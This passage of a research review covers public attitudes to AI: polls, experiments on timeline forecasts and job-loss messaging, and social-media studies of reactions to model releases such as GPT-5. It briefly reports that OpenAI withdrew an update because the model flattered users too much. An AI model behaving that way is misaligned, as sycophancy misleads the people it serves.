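Young adults fit the fading pattern least. In Gallup's 2023 poll, only 30% of 18- to 29-year-olds thought AI did more harm than good, though the overall figure peaked that year. Their share slipped to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. They became more worried as AI became more familiar to them. But in YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, and 27% expected a negative one. People who like AI are also more likely to use it, so we can't tell from a poll whether using it made them more favourable.

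## Experiments on AI timelines, exposure and information

The polls of autumn 2026 couldn't separate the effect of a new model from the effects of an accident, a warning and an election campaign. Experiments are better suited to this. If researchers randomly choose who gets a piece of news, the two groups differ beforehand only by chance, so a clear difference afterwards is probably due to the news.

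However, experimenters have rarely tested how people respond to news of an actual jump in AI capability. They have mostly tested responses to a forecast date, half an hour with a chatbot, a finding from economics or a politician's speech, and people reacted quite differently to each.

### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

Political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the most direct test of whether earlier dates alarm people. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Depending on the group, the text gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the year for this "transformative AI". The fourth group got no date.

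Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as job retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which reproduces the abstract of Menon and Zhang's paper, reports that shorter timelines generally raised neither concern about job loss nor support for any of these policies. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that near events feel more concrete than distant ones and might lead one to expect the most worry in the group that read about 2026. When they pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy preferences.

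UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that people worried about losing a job within the next decade, which is odd because the forecast date was 36 years away. The UC Merced article also says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious". This conflicts with the abstract, which is more reliable because it is the researchers' own summary.

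The 2060 result could easily be due to chance. When researchers compare three groups with the same control group, at least one difference will look significant by luck about 12% of the time, and Menon and Zhang measured several outcomes, which raises that chance. The effect was significant for the 2060 forecast but not for the 2026 one, which doesn't establish that the two forecasts had different effects.

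### Disbelief, firm beliefs or a weak treatment

Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible than 2026. In March 2024, the earlier date was less than three years away, and most workplaces looked much as they always had. Suppose a reader gives a 2% chance that AI will replace most workers by 2026, and thinks experts are twice as likely to forecast this if it is true as if it is false. After reading their forecast, she doubles her odds from 1:49 to 2:49, a probability of about 4%. She has followed Bayes' rule, but a survey would hardly detect the change.

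Disbelief would explain why the most distant date had the clearest effect. However, Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so this is a reasonable guess made after seeing the result. A study could test it by attributing the same 2026 forecast to different sources, such as an AI company, a university and a government statistician.

Another explanation is that people already held firm beliefs, which Menon and Zhang call "stubborn". Participants who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but the change was too small to matter much. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which Zhang found that information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. Firm beliefs about automation therefore can't fully explain why support for policies doesn't change.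 To test this explanation properly, Menon and Zhang would have needed to ask about confidence before people read the text, not only afterward, and check whether the least confident people changed their views most.

The treatment may also have been too weak. Participants read one short text about a subject that had been in the news since ChatGPT came out, and people in the control group had probably seen similar forecasts elsewhere. The effect of the pooled treatments suggests that the text did influence readers. Perhaps the reminder that AI threatens jobs affected them more than the forecast year did.

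Whichever explanation is right, the forecasts barely changed the date by which people expected job losses, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who really come to believe that human-level AI is two years away. If the 2026 text moved the average expected date by only a year or two, even a strong link between timelines and worry would have produced only a tiny change in worry. The null result is much better evidence about how well forecasts persuade people.

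### What the null result rules out

The size of the sample limits how small an effect Menon and Zhang could have detected. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. On that scale, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

√(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057.

The 95% interval therefore extends about 0.11 standard deviations on each side of the estimate. For a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split, that is between five and six percentage points.

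If the measured difference was exactly zero, the experiment rules out effects larger than that. If it was positive but just short of significance, the true effect could be as large as 0.22 standard deviations, or about 11 points. So we can be fairly confident that reading "2026" instead of "2060" doesn't make an extra fifth of Americans afraid for their jobs. But an experiment of this size probably wouldn't have detected the three-point rise that Reuters/Ipsos recorded between August and September 2026.

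### Half an hour with ChatGPT

A person who tries an AI model learns what it can do without trusting a forecaster. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom three office-style tasks. Participants improved a badly written email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing texts on universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The survey took about 28 minutes.

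The table gives the main results. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Statement or question | Without ChatGPT | Change with ChatGPT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or other software is likely to replace my job within five years | 19.1% | −2.7 points | −7.4 to +2.0 |
| I am likely to lose my job because my technological skills are too weak | 9.2% | +0.2 points | −3.3 to +3.7 |
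| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points | +3.1 to +14.5 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points | −14.2 to −2.4 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points | −16.3 to −4.1 |
| The government should ensure training for all who want it (five-point scale) | 4.13 | +0.21 | +0.09 to +0.33 |

Using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity and had no clear effect on their fear for their own jobs. This is strong evidence against the idea that people automatically become more afraid when they see what AI can do. But editing an email mostly shows people that a model is helpful, and someone who watched the same model find a security hole in her bank's software might have reacted differently.

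We also don't know whether anyone was surprised, because the researchers did not ask participants beforehand how well they expected ChatGPT to do. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them and only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers note that any "wow" effect should therefore be weaker than among complete beginners.

People who had used ChatGPT also became more supportive of government-provided training and placed themselves slightly further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues had expected people to want more help from the state because they feared for their own jobs, but that fear didn't rise. They suggest that users expected to benefit but worried about others who would lose out. They proposed this explanation after registering their predictions, so it needs a separate test. The tasks might also have contributed directly,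 because participants with ChatGPT could read its assessment of universal basic income shortly before they answered questions about the welfare state.

### Good and bad news about jobs

Reassuring information can lower concern too. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) started from the observation that the public seemed more pessimistic about automation than most economic research. In February and March 2019, it surveyed 5,147 working or job-seeking adults in the United States and Germany. One group read that new technologies create jobs as well as destroy them, and that a study of industrial robots in several countries had found no net loss of employment. Another read that robots had reduced the share of jobs held by low-skilled workers.

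The first text lowered concern about rising unemployment by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. If the survey's four groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.23. The second text had little effect, probably because respondents already believed it. About 90% expected automation to have unequal effects.

Most of the fall in concern about unemployment was among people pessimistic about technology, but their policy preferences didn't change. Optimists became less supportive of government intervention. In a follow-up survey, Arntz and colleagues found no sign that concerns had returned to their earlier level.

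*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) reports what appear to be the largest effects. Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 American workers and job seekers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They first asked each person to estimate their chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%.

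About half the participants then saw the average estimate that workers in their occupation had given in a 2020 survey. It appeared as a percentage next to their own estimate, in red if it was higher and green if it was lower. The researchers told some participants that the figure came from expert economists at the University of Oxford and others that it was the opinion of people in similar jobs. Whether participants thought the number came from experts made no significant difference.

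Golin and Rauh measured the strength of the news as the gap between the percentage and the worker's own estimate. A gap of 100 percentage points raised support for redistribution, an index of answers about taxes and benefits, by 0.22 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.43). But a gap that large would require a worker who thought she had no risk to learn that her risk was 100%. A more realistic gap of 20 points would, at the same rate, raise support by about 0.04 standard deviations.

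The effect grew faster than this when the news was very bad. Workers who saw a risk at least 50 points above their own estimate scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the redistribution index. They wanted an average income tax rate four percentage points higher, and their stated likelihood of joining a union rose by 9.3 points. Good news didn't systematically lower support for redistribution. Neither kind of news changed people's intentions to retrain or switch occupations.

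These results are compatible with Menon and Zhang's. Nearly as many workers overestimated as underestimated, so the average gap in Golin and Rauh's experiment was only 2.4 points. On average, people who saw a percentage supported redistribution only about 0.06 standard deviations more than people who didn't, a difference that would probably go undetected in an experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's. Golin and Rauh could find the larger effects because they knew each person's estimate beforehand. If Menon and Zhang had asked people when they expected human-level AI before showing them a date, they could have checked whether those who expected it latest reacted most.

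Personal relevance also matters. In another experiment cited by Golin and Rauh, Ladreit found that information about automation's effects on the whole economy changed people's views of the overall risk but not of the risk to their own occupation. Menon and Zhang's texts were closer to this kind of general information.

The experimental effects are much smaller than the differences between people who already fear automation and people who don't. After adjustments for occupation, income and other characteristics, workers who were certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the redistribution index than workers who saw no risk, about four times the effect of a 100-point gap in the information. One reason may be that another factor, such as a history of insecure work, makes people both fear automation and want more redistribution. Another is that people may have moved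 their own estimates only about a quarter of the way towards the number they saw. Golin and Rauh's outcomes don't include a second estimate of job-loss risk, which would have helped to settle this.

### Speeches, petitions and messages

People often learn about a capability jump from somebody who explains what it means. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested the effect of such explanations on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three versions of a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. One predicted new jobs and higher productivity, another predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the third was balanced. A control group read none of these. Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before they could continue,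 so the treatment was probably stronger than a text that people could skim.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 9) and the balanced one by 4.0 (about 2 to 6), while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 (about 0 to 5). The intervals are approximate because they are calculated from the published p-values. Unlike Menon and Zhang, Battiston and colleagues therefore changed people's views about policy. However, they asked whether politicians should do anything at all, which is much easier to agree to than a specific and expensive programme. Their statements also included promises of policies, so people may have been responding to a solution as well as a danger.

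None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology. People can want governments to act on AI without feeling more at risk themselves, as with the British participants who used ChatGPT.

The pessimistic statement didn't make people more willing to sign a petition either. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced this by about three percentage points, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Across all groups, almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on Change.org.

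Differences like this are one reason to be cautious about survey experiments. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) suggest that experiments that ask people to imagine losing their jobs to AI may reveal little about how they behave in real life. They cite Andrew Yang, whose 2020 presidential campaign centred on technological unemployment but did not appeal widely to voters.

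A couple of months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups in their demand for government intervention. With so few participants left, the researchers could easily have missed a lasting effect of less than about five points. The American presidential election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys. The effect Arntz and colleagues found seems to have lasted better, possibly because they gave people a fact to remember, while Battiston and colleagues gave them an opinion.

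In a test of messages about different kinds of danger, with 1,063 respondents, the message about existential risk mobilised people least. If researchers split a sample of that size evenly among four messages, about 266 people see each one, and two messages have to differ by roughly eight or nine percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The ranking of messages in a test like this is therefore less certain than it looks, especially in the middle.

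Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI's risks. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but people remained more worried about present harms such as job loss, bias and disinformation. A message about extinction can therefore increase perceived risk and still be a poor way to get people to act.

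Seeing AI do something may affect people more than reading about it. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others that showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task they performed most often at work. The videos affected support for AI regulation and an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. They are closer to a capability jump than any of the written messages, because the workers watched a machine do something they knew well. But the videos showed an existing ability, so workers who already used such models may not have been surprised.

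### An audience that changed its mind

In contrast to these modest effects, a 2026 study of an audience at Harvard reported a large shift. The audience's median perceived risk rose from 50% to 70% after they heard a speaker on AI risk. The people least familiar with the subject changed most.

A person who moves from 50% to 70% goes from even odds to odds of 7 to 3. Under Bayes' rule, this would make sense if she thought she was a little over twice as likely to hear what she heard in a world where the danger is real as in one where it isn't. That isn't an unreasonable response to a good argument, and people who know little about a subject have more to learn from a good argument.

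But the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who answer the same question again soon after often think about it more carefully the second time. Many people also say "50%" when they mean they have no idea. If the least familiar members of the audience did this, some of them may have formed an opinion rather than become more afraid.

The audience was also self-selected. People who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more interested in the subject than most, and more willing to hear that it is serious. The speech might have had a much smaller effect on people who would not have chosen to attend, or a larger one because more of it would have been new to them.

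Finally, people in an audience can usually tell what the speaker wants them to think. Someone who has just listened for an hour may give a higher number to please the speaker, or because it would feel odd to say the talk had made no difference. Anonymous answers would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

The organisers of such an event could fix much of this with little effort. They could ask a random half of the audience for their estimates before the talk and the other half afterwards, so that no one has two answers to compare. Better still, they could randomly assign people who sign up to this week's talk or next week's, and survey both groups between the two talks. A second survey a month later would help show whether people had changed their minds or were only being polite.

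### How to test surprise itself

None of these experimenters asked people to forecast AI's capabilities and then showed them a result that beat the forecast. Golin and Rauh came closest, but they told participants about other workers' opinions on job loss. The forecasters who revised their estimates after Active Site's laboratory trial had made predictions beforehand, but the result gave most of them a reason to worry slightly less. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial in June 2026 with 1,500 planned participants. It uses videos about how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, so it won't measure surprise at a new AI result either.

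An experiment on surprise could begin by asking people to forecast an AI model's scores on ten tests, such as repairing software, solving mathematics problems and answering questions about laboratory work. The results would already exist, but participants wouldn't know them, for instance because an organisation that evaluates AI models had agreed to hold them back for two weeks. A small payment for accurate forecasts would discourage careless guesses. Participants would also say when they expected AGI, how likely they thought an AI disaster was by 2036 and by 2100, how worried they were, and which policies they supported.

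A week later, the researchers would randomly assign them to five groups:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Result | One real test result, drawn at random from the ten they had forecast |
| Result and reminder | The same, next to their own forecast |
| Accident | A report of a real accident involving an older AI model |
| Warning | A prominent researcher's warning that mentions no new result |
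| Control | An article of similar length about an unrelated technology |

The random draw is needed because surprise depends on what each person expected, so researchers can't assign it directly. People with low forecasts will be surprised more often, and they may also differ in other ways, such as knowing less about AI. With the draw, if a participant predicts 40% on both the software test and the biology test, and the real scores are 45% and 80%, chance decides whether she gets a surprise of 5 points or 40. Since all the results are real, the researchers wouldn't need to deceive anyone.

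They could then estimate the effect of surprise with

change in perceived risk = a + b × (result − forecast) + c × (average forecast),

where a differs from test to test, because a high score in biology may be more frightening than a high score in mathematics. The average forecast covers all ten tests and accounts for how optimistic a person is about AI in general. The number b shows how much perceived risk changes with each point of surprise. The researchers would fit the same equation separately for timelines, worry and policy support, since surprise might affect one and not the others.

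Reminding people of their old forecasts would help to measure hindsight bias. If people react more strongly after the reminder, they had probably forgotten how wrong they were. The accident and warning groups would show whether people find a capability jump more or less alarming than the accidents and warnings that tend to come with it.

The researchers could also check whether people react too much or too little. In the first survey, they would ask how likely a given score would be if AGI arrived by 2036, and how likely if it didn't. Suppose a participant gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2036, and thinks a biology score of at least 80% has a 40% chance in that case and a 10% chance otherwise. After seeing such a score, she should raise her estimate of AGI by 2036 to

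0.25 × 0.40 / (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.10) ≈ 57%.

If she raises it only to 40%, she has moved less than half as far as her own answers imply.

Everyone would answer the main questions again right after reading, then one month and six months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, the study would need about 1,570 people in each. Adjusting for people's first answers would reduce this to about 930 per group, or 4,650 in all, if those answers predicted later ones as well as they did in Annenberg's panel, where the correlation was 0.64. However, only about a quarter of Battiston and colleagues' participants took part in the follow-up. With similar losses, the researchers would have to start with almost 18,000 people to measure the lasting effect equally well.

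A single score on a screen is also less striking than a real launch, which comes with demonstrations and weeks of news coverage. In a more realistic version, researchers would collect forecasts shortly before a major release and give a random half of the participants early access to the new model. The other half would still hear about it from the news and friends, so this would measure the effect of trying the model beyond that of hearing about it. Researchers would still need the version with hidden results to measure the effect of the news alone.

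## Social media reactions to model releases

People who post about a new AI model are reacting to a real launch, often within hours and without being prompted. Participants in experiments mostly read short texts or tried models that already existed. However, people who post on social media are self-selected and choose what to write about. A rise in complaints after a release does not show whether anyone's view of AI's future changed.

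### From posts to percentages

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 35 releases, more than any other study discussed here. It uses 668,063 posts, excluding deleted ones, from October 2022 to December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities that focus on AI companies and their products, such as r/ChatGPT and r/ClaudeAI. A language model identified the roughly 363,000 posts that mentioned a particular company or model, then labelled posts about a single model as positive, neutral or negative towards that model.

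For each release, the researchers compared the weeks before with an equal period after:

change in negativity = (negative posts after / all posts after) − (negative posts before / all posts before).

The period studied for each company depended on how often it released models, and was 25 days for DeepSeek, 46 for OpenAI and 131 for xAI. A longer period includes more posts but also more unrelated events.

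Three people labelled 150 posts by hand, and the model's labels matched the majority verdict on 82% of them. The model correctly labelled 40 of the 42 negative posts (95%) but also labelled 11 of the other 108 as negative (10%). If it makes these errors equally often before and after a release, the measured change in negativity is about 85% of the true change (0.95 − 0.10). The errors could create a false shift only if the release changed how people write, for example by making them more sarcastic.

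A hand check can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for accounts of harm from AI, and the model flagged 575,000. Two researchers then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts. The published scores imply that 15 of the flagged posts weren't about harm and that one of the unflagged posts was. The model therefore found 97% of the harm posts in that sample. But in the full data, unflagged posts outnumber flagged ones by about nine to one, so one miss in 50 would mean around 100,000 missed posts, and the model would have found only about 80% of the harm posts. A single miss is too few for a good estimate, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the mix of posts in the test.

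### Who is missing

Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the general population, and many are American. People who join a forum about a chatbot are also likely to be early adopters. Most users never post. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people. ChatGPT has close to a billion users, so fewer than one in 10,000 appear in the data. Those who do posted about 1.5 times each on average, too little to follow most individuals' opinions over time.

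Rahimzadeh and colleagues also left out posts containing only images or video, and Rowe and colleagues left out comments, where much of the argument on Reddit takes place. Some of the remaining posts were probably written by AI, and the researchers have no reliable way to find them.

People also post more about things that feel new or upset them. Dai and colleagues found that questions about how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% of requests for help on r/ChatGPT in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while complaints that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. They call this the "domestication" of ChatGPT, meaning that users came to treat it as an ordinary product. Twitter users similarly stopped remarking on unusual weather once they had lived through enough of it. A successful use of ChatGPT that someone would have posted about in 2023 may no longer seem worth mentioning, so the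 remaining posts can grow more negative even if users are as satisfied as before.

### Which releases changed the mood

Across the period, 38% of the posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues classified were negative, 42% neutral and 20% positive. The negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. The table shows the changes around eight releases, in percentage points.

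| Release | Posts before → after | Positive | Negative | What people increasingly wrote about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2,264 → 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 | Promised features they couldn't yet use |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7,588 → 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Worse answers, hype, the loss of older models |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 5,149 → 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 | Narrower technical complaints |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 1,058 → 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Programming and automation |
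| Claude 4.1 (Anthropic) | 3,371 → 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 | Falling quality, usage limits |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 119 → 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors and failed access, comparisons with rivals |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 331 → 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, Elon Musk's politics |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 1,805 → 4,130 | +3.7 | +0.1 | Falling quality, new video and image tools |

For 17 of the 35 releases, the mix of positive, neutral and negative posts changed by a statistically significant amount. Chance alone would produce about two such changes. However, the test assumes that posts are independent, but angry posts tend to provoke more angry posts.

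DeepSeek-R1 had the largest rise in negativity, but the estimate is much less precise than the one for GPT-5 because the sample includes only 119 posts from before DeepSeek-R1's release. The 95% interval is roughly 7 to 25 points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 9 to 12 for GPT-5.

Anthropic's six releases from Claude 3 onwards came with discussion that was, on average, 3.0 points more positive and 4.4 points less negative. Including Claude 2, which had ten posts beforehand, changes these averages to 1.1 and 3.1. Rahimzadeh and colleagues treat all company averages as descriptive and make statistical claims only about individual releases. They also checked whether devoted fans explained Anthropic's good reception, but posts about its models were more often negative inside the Claude communities (37%) than outside them (29%).

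Other events can affect the comparison, as they did with Claude 4.1. Anthropic announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before the release and introduced them about three weeks after it. A fault also made the model perform worse for a few days at the end of August 2025. Much of the anger in the weeks after the release was about the limits and the fault, which are weak evidence of how capable the new model was.

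The size of a capability jump seems to be a poor guide to the size of the reaction. GPT-4 was far more capable than its predecessor, yet its release came with 3.6 points less negative discussion and almost no change in positive discussion. The change around o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, was small enough to be due to chance. (It came out within three days of GPT-4.1, so the two releases share nearly all their posts.)

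### Mostly about the product

To find out what people were discussing, Rahimzadeh and colleagues divided the posts into 365 batches of about a thousand. A language model proposed themes for each batch and marked the posts that fitted them. The researchers then merged duplicates, leaving 236 themes. A post could receive only the themes proposed for its own batch, so a theme may seem to rise partly because the model happened to propose it more often in later batches.

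After GPT-5, posts about declining performance rose by 9.3 points, disappointment with hype by 8.8, and complaints about removed features by 6.8. DeepSeek-R1 drew the most negative reaction in the study. It attracted nineteen times as many posts as before its release, and many of the newcomers couldn't get it to work because the company's servers were overloaded. But those who compared it with other models were often impressed by its ability and price, and it alarmed investors that same month.

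GPT-4o produced the largest change in any theme, a 19.4-point rise in posts about a gap between expectations and reality. This was mainly because OpenAI had demonstrated live voice and video features that most users couldn't yet try. Users were surprised by a result that fell short of a forecast, but the forecast came from OpenAI's own demonstration.

The researchers examined six releases most closely and listed the five themes that rose most after each. One of these 30 themes, ethics and bias after GPT-5.1, clearly concerns harm to society. Another, which rose after DeepSeek-R1, combines privacy with the wish to run the model on one's own computer. Nearly all the others are about features, access, reliability, price or ways of using the model. None is about job loss, the arrival of AGI or catastrophe.

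After GPT-5's release, the share of posts raising concerns about trust and safety fell by 3.3 percentage points. The total number of posts grew by only a fifth, so an increase in other complaints could explain the whole drop only if trust and safety had previously come up in at least about one post in five. Otherwise, the number of posts about trust and safety also fell.

The study may have missed concern about AI risk on social media. The researchers searched forums about products and asked the language model for themes in "how users perceive and use LLMs" (large language models). Somebody who fears losing control of AI might post elsewhere, or might not name a particular model. A study of general technology or politics forums could find a very different balance.

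Rowe and colleagues looked directly for posts about harm from AI and found that these spiked briefly after particular events at AI companies. Concerns about AI agents' access to private data, employers adopting AI too early and the loss of AI companions grew more steadily. But the 575,000 posts can't be used to estimate what share of all talk about AI is about harm, because the researchers chose the 1,000 communities with the highest proportion of such posts. They also left out hypothetical dangers unless the writer expressed distress, so a calm post arguing that AGI might be uncontrollable by 2030 would not count, even though it states a perceived risk more clearly than many anxious posts do.

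Social media posts may reveal personal harms sooner than distant ones. Dai and colleagues found that posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or becoming attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They estimate that a monitoring system could have detected the trend that October. Public debate began only in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update because it made the model flatter users too much.

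### ChatGPT's first months on Twitter

Most studies of ChatGPT's launch used Twitter (now X), which then gave researchers cheap access to its data. These studies consistently found that the tone was mainly neutral or positive. In *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023) classified 314,645 tweets from December 2022 to June 2023 and found that 35% were positive, 46% neutral and 19% negative. The negative share fell from 22% in December to 14% in June.

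In *ChatGPT*, Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023) covered the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release in more detail. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 2 (positive), the weekly average sentiment of tweets fell from a peak of about 1.15 to 1.10, with brief rises after each of three product updates. The average fell because positive tweets gave way to neutral ones, while the share of negative tweets hardly changed.

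Leiter and colleagues also used a classifier to detect surprise, which it found in about 10% of tweets, a share that rose over the ten weeks. At first, more of the surprised tweets were positive than negative (4,942 to 4,372), but after the second update the two were about equal. These figures are rough, because the classifier tended to label any question as surprise. When the researchers read 20 tweets labeled as surprised, only 12 expressed surprise. Fear was much rarer, and together with anger, sadness and disgust it made up 2.7% of tweets. In a sample of 18 tweets that expressed fear about ChatGPT, half the writers were frightened by how capable it was.

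For *ChatGPT in education*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected tweets about ChatGPT and education from December 2022 to the end of March 2023. The tweets were generally positive, with worries about academic integrity, students' learning and skills, the model's limitations, policy and social issues, and jobs. The data end within days of the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, too early to show whether the letter had a lasting effect on the mood. The tweets that Koonchanok and colleagues studied continue into June and show no lasting turn against ChatGPT. Pew's polls of Americans, however, showed a large rise in concern between December 2022 and August 2023, which anyone gauging public opinion from Twitter that spring would have missed.

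### New voices or changed minds?

Average sentiment toward a model can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 programmers discuss a model in its first week and 40% of them are positive. A month later, the programmers' views are the same, but 1,000 writers have joined in, of whom 20% are positive. The overall positive share has dropped from 40% to 30%.

After ChatGPT's launch, the later people first tweeted about it, the less positive their tweets were on average, according to *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million people in 117 countries, and worked out many users' occupations and countries from their profiles. They conclude that the discussion became less positive mainly because sceptics joined it. Tracking the early users' tweets week by week would be a more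 direct test of whether those users also became less positive.

Programmers joined the Twitter discussion earlier than writers. Users were about 10% more likely to join at any given moment for each additional point of programming skill their occupation required, on a standard American scale. The odds of a tweet being positive rather than neutral were about 9% higher for each point of mathematical skill and about 10% lower for each point of writing skill. In December 2022, when a man described how he had used ChatGPT and other AI tools to publish a children's book, many writers, editors and artists, who had more to lose from such tools than other people did, responded angrily.

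Users in countries that score high on individualism also joined the discussion earlier and were more negative. Users in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty were less likely to be positive. Both cultural measures describe whole countries, so they may reflect other national differences, such as income or how many people use Twitter.

Journalists are of special interest because they pass the news on to others. *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin, 2024) compared 959,380 tweets by staff of 18 major American news outlets in the two months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The journalists used more positive words afterwards, and the result held after adjustment for holiday vocabulary and the general mood on Twitter. But this is weak evidence about what they thought of ChatGPT, because the study included their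 tweets on every subject. The tone could also have improved because politics became less heated after the American midterm elections, which took place three weeks before the launch.

### GPT-5: disappointed users and rising scores

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's demonstrations emphasised programming tests and fewer false statements, but many users mainly noticed that the new model didn't talk like the old one. Some described the change as the first "killing" of an AI model. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

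Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied about 1,500 posts from the campaign on X to keep GPT-4o. Some people had spent months learning the model's habits and building their work around it. Others grieved for what felt like a companion. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) categorised about 57,000 posts. Of these, 30% were about users' own experiences with GPT-4o and their views of OpenAI's response, and 11% were about petitions and other organised action. These posters had lost something they were using, and many would have been upset however capable the replacement was.

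Two measures of AI capability suggest that progress had not stalled when OpenAI released GPT-5. METR's January 2026 table gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes at a 50% success rate, compared with 121 minutes for o3, released less than four months earlier. At that pace, the horizon would double about every four and a half months. Even if GPT-5's figure were a fifth too high, it would still be well above o3's. Epoch AI's index of general capability shows a smaller gain, from 148.0 for o3-pro to 150.0 for GPT-5, but o3-pro was only two months old at the time.

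The users' complaints and the test results could both be accurate, because METR measures software tasks, while many of the complaints were about creative writing, memory and warmth. A novelist used to working with GPT-4o might get worse help from GPT-5 even as a programmer got better help. One commenter quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that GPT-5 was sometimes better than its predecessor and sometimes behind its competitors. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) noted that no published study had yet tested whether the newer models were colder.

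Many people had also waited more than two years for a model called GPT-5 and expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had meanwhile released several models stronger than GPT-4 under other names, so GPT-5 seemed a modest step to anyone who had followed them. Users who had stayed with GPT-4o could have noticed a larger gain, but they had lost a familiar model.

Some commentators drew conclusions about timelines within days of GPT-5's release. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, posted on X that "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, since the leading companies' models had similar abilities. Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. In the *New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

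Whether GPT-5 should have changed someone's AGI timeline depends on what they had predicted. People who expected it to be far above the existing trend had good reason to move their date for AGI later. The anger on Reddit was much weaker evidence, because users would probably have resented losing GPT-4o whether progress was fast or slow. Consistent with this, negative posts fell by 4.3 points after the release of GPT-5.1 three months later, mostly because fewer people were complaining about the switch from GPT-4o.

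### Do posts change timelines?

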